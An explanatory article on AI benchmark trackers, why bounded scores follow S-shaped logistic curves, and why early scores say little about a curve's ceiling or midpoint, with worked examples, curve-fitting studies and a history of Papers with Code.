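# AI benchmark trackers and the difficulty of extrapolating logistic progress curves

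## What trackers record and why bounded scores form an S-curve

An AI benchmark tracker is a public collection of AI systems' scores on standard tests, with the name of each system and the date of each result. Researchers, companies and governments use trackers to judge how fast AI is improving, and some extend the plotted lines to estimate when a system will reach a given score. Most of these scores have a maximum, usually 100%. Over several years, they tend to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the 1830s to describe population growth. The main obstacle to forecasting from trackers is that the early part of such a curve gives little information about where and when it will level off.

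### Benchmarks, entries and the state-of-the-art line

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Each task, or item, may be an exam question, a photograph to label or a software bug to fix. The most common scoring rule is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, so 430 correct answers out of 500 is a score of 86%.

A tracker entry usually lists the task, dataset, metric, model, date and source of the figure. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analysed thousands of benchmarks from Papers with Code, a large repository of published results. In one of their examples, the task is answering questions about pictures, the dataset is VQA v1, the metric is accuracy, and five models set successive records between October 2015 and April 2017. Higher values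 are better for accuracy but worse for error rate, so plotting the two together requires reversing one of them.

Tracker entries leave out a lot of information. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation it may use for an answer. Two entries for the same model can differ for those reasons alone. *AI Measurement Science* makes the more basic criticism that average accuracy does little to explain why a model succeeds or to show where it fails.

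Most plots of progress show the state of the art, or SOTA, which is the best score that anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date. It is a running maximum:

SOTA(t) = the largest score reported at or before time t

If five successive models score 62%, 58%, 71%, 69% and 74%, the SOTA line shows 62%, 62%, 71%, 71% and 74%. Because the line tracks the best score so far, it can never fall, and a lucky run or an inflated result stays on it until a better one comes along. The line stays flat until someone sets a new record, and a flat stretch may mean only that nobody has run a strong system on the test. Ott and colleagues offer three possible explanations for a long halt: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the highest value the benchmark allows. They use "saturation" only for a halt at that highest value, while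 "stagnation" covers a halt at any level.

### The logistic formula and its log-odds

The lowest and highest meaningful scores on a benchmark often differ from 0% and 100%. The floor is the score from guessing or some trivial method, such as 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options or 50% on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer. The ceiling is the score a perfect system would get. It can be below 100% because wrong answer keys and mislabelled examples cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

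For a score S that starts near zero, the logistic curve is

S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where L is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and k the steepness, in units of "per year" if t is in years. At the midpoint the score is L/2 and rises at its fastest rate, kL/4 a year. Long before the midpoint the formula is almost the same as L·exp(k(t − t0)), which is plain exponential growth. Long after it, the gap between score and ceiling shrinks exponentially at the same rate k. If the test has a floor F, the curve becomes

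S(t) = F + (L − F) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

and the midpoint lies halfway between floor and ceiling. On a four-option test without faulty items that is 62.5%, so a system at 50% is still in the lower half of its S.

A simple transformation straightens the curve. Divide the score by the distance that remains to the ceiling, then take the natural logarithm:

ln(S / (L − S)) = k(t − t0)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which rises in a straight line with slope k. (With a floor, S − F replaces S in the numerator.) At 10% of the ceiling the odds are 1/9 and at 90% they are 9, so the log-odds must grow by ln(9) − ln(1/9) = ln(81), or about 4.39. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/k, which is about 2.2 years if k is 2 a year. With the same k, the score takes 1.1 years to gain the 40 points from 50% to 90% of the ceiling, and 1.2 years to gain the next nine.

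A bounded score cannot grow exponentially for long. The Substack essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* illustrates this with GDPval, a benchmark that measures how often AI output beats the work of human professionals. An exponential curve fitted to GDPval scores stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days. At that rate, it would cross 100%, the maximum possible score, around 21 April.

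### How a mix of easy and hard items produces the S

The 100% limit explains why a score must level off, but not why it starts slowly or levels off gradually. The usual explanation for both involves the benchmark's items.

Suppose a test has 100 items, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 10, and a system solves an item if its ability is at or above the item's level. Suppose also that the best system's ability rises by one level every six months. In one version of the test, the difficulties bunch around the middle, with 2, 5, 12, 19, 24, 19, 12, 5 and 2 items at levels 1 to 9. In a second version they bunch more tightly, with 25 items at level 4, 50 at level 5 and 25 at level 6. A third version has 10 items at each of the ten levels.

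| Years | Ability level | Score, bunched | Score, tightly bunched | Score, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 7% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 38% | 25% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 5 | 62% | 75% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 6 | 81% | 100% | 60% |
| 3.5 | 7 | 93% | 100% | 70% |
| 4.0 | 8 | 98% | 100% | 80% |
| 4.5 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 5.0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

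On the bunched test, the score follows an S-curve even though ability rises at a constant rate. At low ability, each new level makes only a handful of additional items solvable. In the middle, each level adds up to 24, and near the top few items are left to add. The score at any ability level is the share of items with difficulty at or below that level, so a hump-shaped distribution of difficulties always produces an S-curve.

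The spread of item difficulty also sets the steepness of the curve. Interpolating between the rows shows that the bunched test takes about 2.25 years to go from 10% to 90%, which matches a logistic curve with k near 2. The tightly bunched test takes 1.1 years, for a k near 4. The even test takes four years, and its score rises in a straight line to 100% instead of following an S-curve. Designers tend to write a test for one kind of examinee, such as physics graduate students, so it is reasonable to expect some bunching, though it isn't guaranteed. If a test had half its items at levels 1 to 3 and the other half at levels 7 to 9, the same steady growth in ability would raise the score to 50%, leave it flat for two years, and then raise it again.

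### The item response model

Real systems do not switch overnight from failing an item to solving it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing, replaces the switch with a probability. In its two-parameter form, the chance that an examinee of ability θ answers item i correctly is

P_i(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

where b_i is the item's difficulty and a_i its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. The expected score on the whole test is the sum of these chances over all the items. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) works through a test of four items for an examinee of ability 1.0: the chances are 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, and the expected score is 2.61 out of 4.

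Baker's exercises show the same result as the table, using this smoother model. Ten items with difficulties between −0.8 and 0.8 produce a well-defined S, while ten items spaced evenly from −3 to 1.5 produce a nearly straight line over most of that range. Some mixtures of items produce a small plateau partway up. Accounting for guessing adds a parameter to each item, the chance that an examinee with very low ability answers it correctly. The floor of the test is the sum of those chances, so a hundred four-option questions at 0.25 each give a floor of 25 points.

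AI analysts often have only each model's total score, not its results on individual items, so they apply the same formula to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues model a score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. They assumed that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless a test is far too hard or far too easy, and chose a sigmoid as a simple, smooth version of that assumption rather than deriving it from a deeper principle. They also noted that scores look roughly sigmoidal against both time and computing power.

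Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research organisation's capability index, compares two benchmarks of equal fitted difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model must gain about 35 capability points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If models gained a steady ten points a year, that rise would take about three and a half years on WeirdML and sixteen months on ARC-AGI.

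If ability grows steadily, as θ = θ0 + gt, the item formula becomes a logistic curve in time with k = a·g, where a is the test's discrimination and g is the yearly growth in ability. Only this product can be estimated from a single curve, so fast-improving systems on a test with widely spread items can produce the same plot as slow-improving systems on a test with tightly bunched items.

Whether ability grows steadily depends on the scale used to measure it. Ability in this model has no natural unit, so one can stretch the scale or shift its zero point without changing the predicted scores, as long as difficulties and slopes change to match. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others would turn steady growth into unsteady growth, and only the assumed logistic shape rules this out. One remedy is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues,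 2026) fits the two-parameter model to AI results and anchors the difficulty of each task to the time people need to complete it. One can then express growth in ability in hours of human work, although whether equal steps on that scale are equal steps in ability is a matter of judgement.

### Other causes, and which of them predict a logistic curve

The item explanation gives an exact logistic curve only in special cases. If every item has the same difficulty and discrimination, and ability grows steadily, the score follows the same logistic curve as a single item. The result is also exact if systems solve items at a sharp threshold and the difficulties follow a logistic distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution instead, the score follows the cumulative normal curve, which stays within about one percentage point of a suitably scaled logistic. That is close enough for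 most purposes, but it can mislead a forecaster who has only early scores, because one point can be most of a score in the lower tail. Skewed or clustered difficulties can give a lopsided curve or one with steps.

Changes in research attention can also produce an S-curve. Few teams work on a new benchmark at first, more join as it becomes known, and teams leave once the remaining gains look small. If each month of a team's work adds a similar amount of progress, total progress grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The result is a sigmoid, but it is logistic only if attention rises and falls along one specific bell shape.

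Diminishing returns to a single method are another. A new technique improves quickly while its obvious refinements are still untried, and later refinements bring less. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an online essay on forecasting, treats the logistic as one member of a broad family in which growth looks exponential until diminishing returns set in. The logistic is the member whose growth follows

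dS/dt = kS(1 − S/L)

so that the brake, the factor in brackets, weakens growth in direct proportion to how much of the ceiling the score has used up. There is no strong reason why returns to a machine-learning method should diminish in exactly that way. The Gompertz curve replaces the bracket with ln(L/S) and is just as plausible a sigmoid, but it is steepest at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it left the floor. The limit of a method can also lie well below the ceiling of the test, in which case a better method may start a second S on top of the first.

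Faulty items change the upper end of the S-curve, although they do not create the S-shape by themselves. If 8 of 100 items have wrong answer keys, a perfect system scores about 92%, so the curve flattens early. If items are ambiguous, later systems may gain some of those marks by learning what the test's writers probably meant, and the score then keeps rising slowly long after a symmetric curve would have levelled off.

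### A flattening score and a slowing ability

A flattening SOTA line shows that AI is improving more slowly only if each percentage point stands for the same amount of ability. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* infers a slowdown from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which the newest models in its data score about 94%. The essay says that the chart, taken at face value, is evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". It is right about the scores, and right that an exponential is the wrong curve to fit to them. But percentage points do not stand for equal amounts of ability on the bunched test in the table, where the score gains 24 points in one half-year and 2 points in another while ability gains exactly one level in both. For the same reason, the steep middle of the curve is no better as evidence of a speed-up.

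Scores near either end also carry less information. Epoch AI notes in a summary of its method that an extremely good model and a merely very good one can both score 100%, and that bad models of different ability can likewise tie at the floor. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates this loss using Epoch AI's capability scale and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% places a model at 161.6 on the scale with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% places it at 176 with an uncertainty of 4. The post warns that its assumption of constant noise works poorly near the ends of the curve, so the second figure is only a rough guide. Designers can widen the useful range by varying the difficulty of the questions, but fewer questions then measure each level of ability, which makes the results noisier.

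When a score flattens, progress in ability may have slowed too. Log-odds help distinguish a real slowdown from the flattening that occurs near a ceiling, provided the ceiling is known. For example, the best score on a benchmark might be 50% one year, 88% the next and 93% the year after. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rise by 2.0 in the first interval and only 0.6 in the second, which looks like a sharp slowdown. If the ceiling is 93.4% because about 7 in 100 items are faulty, the log-odds rise by about 2.65 in both intervals, so the pace is steady.

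## Why the early part of an S-curve does not reveal its end

Log-odds are of little help to someone who has only early scores and no known ceiling. The ceiling and the midpoint both lie ahead, and the scores so far carry almost no information about either. The growth equation of the logistic curve shows why:

dS/dt = kS(1 − S/L)

The ceiling L appears only in the brake, 1 − S/L. When the score is 2% of the ceiling, the brake equals 0.98, so the score grows almost as fast as it would with no ceiling at all. The early part of the curve is therefore close to an exponential:

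S(t) ≈ L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(kt)

The growth rate of early scores determines k, and their level on a given date then determines the product L·exp(−k·t0), but not the ceiling L and the midpoint t0 separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint ln(2)/k years later leaves the product unchanged, so the early scores barely change.

### Two curves with the same first two years

Suppose k is 1.5 a year for two curves. Curve A has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at year 4. Curve B has a ceiling of 50 and reaches its midpoint ln(2)/1.5 years earlier (about 0.46 years), at year 3.54. The product L·exp(−k·t0) is about 0.25 for both.

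| Year | Curve A | Curve B | Gap | Sampling error, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 15.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 45.0 | 36.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 95.3 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the typical error from testing a system on 500 questions instead of an unlimited supply of similar ones. This sampling error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for a true success rate p and n questions, calculated here from curve A's score. At year 2 the error is about 1 point, and the gap between the curves is 0.2 points. A test would need about 39,000 questions to make that gap twice the sampling error. Growth rates don't help either, because at year 2 curve A is doubling every 5.8 months and curve B every 6.1.

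Even at year 3, the gap is less than twice the error. The gap becomes obvious over the next six months, but by then curve B has reached its midpoint, so much less is left to forecast.

The example also understates the difficulty, because it gives both curves the same steepness, k. A forecaster normally has to estimate k as well, and a small change in it can hide most of the remaining gap between the curves' early values. A curve with a ceiling of 50, a midpoint at 3.46 and k = 1.54 stays within 0.05 points of curve A throughout the first two years, but at year 6 it is near 49 while curve A is at 95.

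### How much of the curve a fit needs

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable even from early data, since three exact scores at different dates determine all three of the curve's parameters. But real scores are never exact, and *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the ceiling as weakly identifiable because a little noise in the early data leaves a huge range of ceilings that fit about equally well.

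John D. Cook's blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* shows how hard it is to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from early data. He generated 16 points from a curve with ceiling 1, steepness 1 and midpoint 0, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. The program failed to find an answer with points from time −5 to −2, when the curve has reached 12% of its ceiling, and failed again with points up to the midpoint. With points up to time 2, when the curve is at 88%, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, at 95%, the range was 0.90 to 1.18.

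Adding more points from the same early stretch did not solve the problem of the failed fits. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 points from the left tail, using a Bayesian method that always returns an answer. It estimated the steepness well, with a 90% interval from 0.91 to 1.01, but the height and midpoint remained poorly determined. Early data constrain the height L and the midpoint t0 almost only through the product L·exp(−k·t0), so a greater height can be offset by a later midpoint.

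If one refits the curve after each new noisy point, the fitted ceiling swings around during the exponential phase and can still be wrong in the nearly straight middle. It tends to settle only when the points begin to level off. Sandberg and colleagues tried this kind of refitting on a simulated epidemic whose true midpoint came around day 20. Before then, each forecast put the midpoint close to the day the forecast was made. They also cite a sensitivity analysis of a similar growth model, in which early observations were informative about the growth rate k but hardly at all about the ceiling L, and late observations were informative about L but not k.

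Real outbreaks behave similarly. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, finds that its method could detect turning points only five to ten days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that in Brazil's 2015–16 Zika outbreak, the estimated final number of cases stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

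### Brakes that leave no trace in early data

All of this assumes a logistic curve, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that forecasters are rarely entitled to that assumption. They write the growth equation in a more general form,

dS/dt = k·H(S)·S

where H is any brake that starts at 1 when the score is zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic curve uses H = 1 − S/L. Another possible brake is

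H(S) = min(1, 2 − 2S/L)

which stays at exactly 1 until the score reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to fall. Growth up to that point is a pure exponential. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest of them reaches 0.25, and no amount of perfect data from before that point could tell them apart. The ceiling is then unidentifiable, which is worse than being hard to estimate. Fitting a logistic curve anyway will produce a number for the ceiling, but that number comes from the choice of formula.

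Something similar to this artificial-looking brake happens when the early part of a process involves a different group from the later part. Sandberg and colleagues simulate two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. In the first epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and everyone becomes infectious after one day. In the second, 10% of the small group and none of the large group are immune, and people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case counts match for about 18 days and then diverge sharply.

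A benchmark can have the same structure. If existing systems already use a method that can solve a fifth of its items, and the rest require something new, the early scores come almost entirely from that fifth. A curve fitted to those scores may describe progress on the easy items very well without indicating when systems will solve the others.

### Low ceilings, early midpoints and the case for careful fitting

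Forecasts from sigmoids tend to underestimate how long growth will last and how far it will go. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues plot the many later predictions of an imminent world peak, which kept failing as production rose, even though forecasters had plenty of data and oil is finite. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a July 2020 paper that forecast a peak in COVID-19 cases in late October of that year and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. When they wrote in September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

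A logistic curve fitted to data from before its midpoint tends to place that midpoint too close to the present. It also tends to put the ceiling near twice the current level, because a logistic curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling. If the best system scores 20%, for example, the fit would suggest a ceiling of about 40%. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts early and strongly, in which case it may be an upper bound.

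Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent decades fitting logistic curves, agrees about the bias but still defends the method. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) describes some 35,000 fits that he and the mathematician Alain Debecker made to simulated data. They varied the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered, then tabulated the errors to expect. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. The simulations also showed a trade-off between steepness and ceiling, in which a 10% lower steepness could go with a ceiling up to twice as high.

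This result conflicts with the pessimists less than it seems to, because it requires half the curve and comes from data that really were logistic. Its 20% margin of error is also too wide for most benchmarks. If the true ceiling is 100%, the estimate could fall anywhere from 80% to 120%, and anyone who has read some of the questions can probably estimate the ceiling more accurately without fitting a curve. On a 500-question test, a score of 4.7% has a sampling error equal to a fifth of the score, so the early entries would not meet the 10% requirement.

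In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) says a forecaster should have a reason to expect logistic growth, ideally that something is multiplying while competing for a limited resource. A good fit over a large section of the curve can substitute for such a reason. To offset the bias towards low ceilings, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points most heavily. He admits that this takes judgement.

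Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, and critics took this as a failure of the method. He replied that the miss was smaller than the error his tables allow at 95% confidence. (The 1994 summary gives 90% for what seems to be the same rule.) His reply is fair, but the forecast still erred on the low side, which is the bias he had tried to remove.

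Modis also limits his forecasts to what he calls natural circumstances, meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. A competitor's new product does not invalidate a sales forecast if competitors were launching products all along. By the same reasoning, a steady run of larger models would not invalidate a benchmark forecast, but a training method with no precedent in the data might.

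Curve-fitting can also overestimate the final level. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* warns that models with exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic's final size if they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour. If a sigmoid fit has probably set the ceiling too low, that does not justify using a model with no ceiling.

### What remains uncertain when the ceiling is roughly known

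The ceiling is easier to estimate for benchmarks than for oil fields or epidemics, because scores cannot exceed 100% and the true ceiling is often not far below that. Curve B's ceiling of 50 would be an odd guess for a well-made test. Fixing L leaves two parameters to estimate, and the product L·exp(−k·t0) then gives the midpoint t0 if k is accurate.

*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests drawing a pure exponential through the early data on a graph, then guessing how the real turning point will relate to it. For a logistic curve, no guess is needed because the exponential crosses the ceiling at exactly t0, when the actual score is half the ceiling. With the late-acting brake described above, the curve is steepest ln(2)/k years before the crossing, or about five and a half months if k is 1.5. The shape of the brake therefore matters even when the ceiling is known, but the resulting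 error in the midpoint is modest in this case.

The error in k is usually worse. Suppose a tracker has two entries for a 500-question test with a ceiling of 100, and both fall exactly on curve A. The first system answered five or six questions correctly at year 1, and the second answered about 24 at year 2. The log-odds rise by 1.5 between them, but with so few correct answers the sampling error on that rise is roughly 0.5, so the data are consistent with any steepness from 1.0 to 2.0 a year. If we treat the second score as exact, the midpoint could fall anywhere from year 3.5 to year 5, and scores could reach 90 anywhere from year 4.6 to year 7.2.

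Guessing makes the early part of the curve even harder to read. On a 500-question test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a sampling error of 1.9 points. If Curve A were rescaled to run from 25% to 100%, it would be only 3.6 points above the guessing average at year 2.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from the COVID-19 literature that logistic forecasts become reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. They would trust it only with independent evidence for the ceiling, and even then a forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. A benchmark often provides evidence for the ceiling. But the rule gives little warning of the midpoint, because a logistic curve with k = 1.5 reaches it less than six months after passing a third of its ceiling.

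They also tested how much it helps to know the growth rate in advance. They took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, all before the midpoint, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method began by treating every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, and the middle of that range is the true ceiling. The estimates also varied slightly more from trial to trial when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 compared with 0.14.

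Information from outside the curve can be more useful than another fit to the same points. The Zika study used the mosquito season to fix the turning point, since mosquito numbers in Brazil fall sharply from May. Its estimate of the final case count then stabilized as more data came in. For a benchmark, the equivalent information might be the difficulty of the remaining items or the pace of progress on similar tests.

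Even a perfect estimate of k describes only the past, because the steepness of a benchmark curve depends on how fast systems improve, and that can change. On curve A, the log-odds at year 2 are −3, so at k = 1.5 the midpoint is two years away. If progress doubles in speed, the midpoint is one year away, and if progress halves in speed, it is four years away. The first two years of scores give no evidence about which of these will happen.

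Near the top, small doubts about the ceiling matter again. Rearranging the log-odds formula gives the time at which the curve reaches a score S:

t = t0 + ln(S/(L − S))/k

With k = 1.5 and a ceiling of L = 100, the curve reaches a score of 90 1.5 years after the midpoint. If faulty items hold the ceiling at 92, it takes 2.5 years. With a ceiling of 90.5 it takes almost 3.5 years, and with a ceiling of 90 or less the curve never reaches 90. A difference of a few points in the ceiling would hardly affect a forecast of when systems will pass 50%, but it can more than double the wait for 90%.

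It is also hard to tell when a system has truly reached 90%. On a 500-question test, the sampling error near that score is 1.3 points, so a system with a true rate of 88.5% could score 90% with moderate luck, and the result would stay on the SOTA line. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that this problem gets worse as a test ages, because fewer items still separate the systems.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a regression across many benchmarks to distinguish saturated ones from unsaturated ones. It finds that saturation is most consistently linked to a benchmark's age and the size of its test set, with no strong effect from task format. The regression separates the two groups almost perfectly, but recognising a saturated benchmark is easier than predicting the year an unsaturated one will saturate.

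### Growth curves fitted to MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared how well a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line fit the running-maximum scores on five AI benchmarks, before studying whether AI abilities rise together. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions across 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

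He chose between the curves with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln(Λ)

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters and Λ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed scores are under the fitted curve. A closer fit lowers the AIC and each extra parameter raises it by 2, so adding a parameter lowers the AIC only if it improves the fit enough to offset that increase. The curve with the lowest AIC is preferred, and only the differences between curves matter. If one curve's AIC is higher than another's by d, its support relative to the other is exp(−d/2).

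| Benchmark | Points | Logistic AIC | Gompertz AIC | Line AIC | Chosen curve | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | none |

Most of these comparisons are close to ties. On MMLU, the Gompertz curve has about 90% of the logistic's support and the straight line has 58%. On HumanEval, the logistic has 58% of the Gompertz curve's support. The choice between the two sigmoids matters for a forecast because a Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more slowly, but the data hardly favour either. GPQA Diamond is the only one of the five tests on which both sigmoids have clearly more support than the straight line.

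Even that result depends on how parameters are counted and penalised. Each sigmoid has four parameters, and plain AIC penalises flexible curves too little when points are scarce. The standard correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of points. On MMLU this adds 20 to each sigmoid and 3 to the line, which puts the line well ahead. On GPQA Diamond the logistic keeps a lead of 2, but loses it if the noise level is also counted as a parameter, as it usually is. Seven points therefore cannot support a four-parameter curve, though progress on MMLU cannot stay linear indefinitely, since a rising line must eventually pass 100%. The points are also not independent, because each running maximum is at least as high as the one before it.

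The fitted ceilings call for the same caution. The GPQA Diamond ceiling is 92%, yet the newest models in the Substack essay's data score about 94%. Different test conditions could explain the two-point gap, but sigmoid fits, when they fail, also usually put the ceiling too low. The HumanEval ceiling is 104%, which is an impossible score. Krakauer notes that the test has not saturated, and his fit evidently allowed the ceiling to exceed the maximum. A forecaster could cap it at 100%, but the ceiling would then come mostly from the test's scoring rule rather than the data. The same shortage of data points makes it harder to tell whether the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing exponentially or along a sigmoid, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) acknowledges about its own comparison.

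*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, although its curves run over the number of samples drawn instead of calendar time. It reports a fitted ceiling only for curves that have almost stopped rising over the last fifth of their range, and would give only a lower bound for any other curve. For a benchmark whose best score is still climbing, the lower bound could be the best score so far, and the upper bound 100%.

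## Papers with Code: compiling results on thousands of benchmarks

Krakauer had between seven and ten points per benchmark, too few to tell most of his candidate curves apart. A tracker that covers thousands of benchmarks can show how often progress follows an S-curve, and a forecaster can use data from other benchmarks to make up for the points that one benchmark lacks. Papers with Code, a website that began in 2018 and closed in 2025, was the largest collection of this kind. Its curves have several shapes besides the S, partly because of AI progress itself and partly because of how people entered, missed and rescaled the results.

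### The EFF notebook of 2017

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, made an earlier attempt in 2017. It wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions, but could find no good single source for the best results across the field, so it launched its own as a public notebook of data and code.

*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) divided the field into problems, such as image classification, each with one or more metrics. Each metric had a list of dated measurements. Eckersley and Nasser merged several existing collections, including a history of computer chess ratings and a website of machine-vision results, and typed in other scores from research papers. They also wrote programs to copy results from websites and tables, then corrected some of the output by hand.

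Contributors were to date each result by the first version of the paper that contained the score, because researchers often post a paper online and revise it months later. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first 100 measurements. Dating errors matter on a steep curve. If k is 1.5 a year and a 50% result is dated eight months too late, the tracker shows 50% when the best system had already reached about 73%.

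The notebook was active only during 2017, and a notice at the top now warns readers not to treat it as up to date. The hope was that volunteers would take it over. People who asked why a dataset was missing were told, "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!"

### Tables of tasks, datasets and metrics

Papers with Code divided the same work among many more people. Robert Stojnic, then head of the company Atlas ML, created the site to link machine-learning papers to their code. A new version in early 2019 added more than 500 leaderboards and 950 tasks, according to Synced's *AI Study Guide* (2019). The site joined Facebook AI that December, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*. By 2021 it covered more than 5,000 benchmarks.

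Each leaderboard combined a task, a dataset and a metric, for example image classification, ImageNet and top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the system's first guess is right). Anyone could add a model's score. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why researchers needed such tables with the example of ten language-modelling papers submitted to the same conference. The papers compared their systems with a "best" earlier result, but those results differed by more than 50 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

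Copying scores out of papers by hand is slow and led to omissions and errors, so Kardas and colleagues, several of whom worked on the site, built a program to do part of the job. It finds the results tables, labels each cell as a model, dataset, metric or something else, and matches each number to a leaderboard. In a test on leaderboards that people had already filled in, only 37% of the complete records it extracted were right, and it found only 23% of the records it should have found. The program was more useful as an assistant that proposed the five most likely leaderboards for a number a person had selected in a table. With correctly labelled tables and a hand-made list of synonyms, the five included the right one for 85% of speech-recognition records and 97% of records for labelling image regions.

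The program also kept only each paper's best result on each leaderboard. This is enough to plot a SOTA line, but it discards the weaker runs that would show how much of a record was luck.

Comparing leaderboards first required standardizing the names of their metrics. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks*, found more than 800 metric names in the Papers with Code data, with over 60 variants for some metrics. Two of the researchers spent several months merging these names and sorting the tasks into a hierarchy. The resulting Intelligence Task Ontology contained 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets from 7,649 papers. This is about seven results per dataset on average, and most results do not set a record.

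### The closure of the site and its revival

Meta, Facebook's parent company, shut down the site in July 2025, around the 24th or 25th according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. The old address now redirects to a page of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CodeSOTA is a rival tracker that hopes to attract the old site's users, but its account of the redirect is easy to check. The old data remain in a public archive that is no longer updated.

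In May 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a successor at a similar address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 results after the first week. In a discussion of the launch, Niels said that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, while he checks the results himself. A commenter there, who said he had acquired the original site for Facebook, wrote that the company had "let the original community resource rot".

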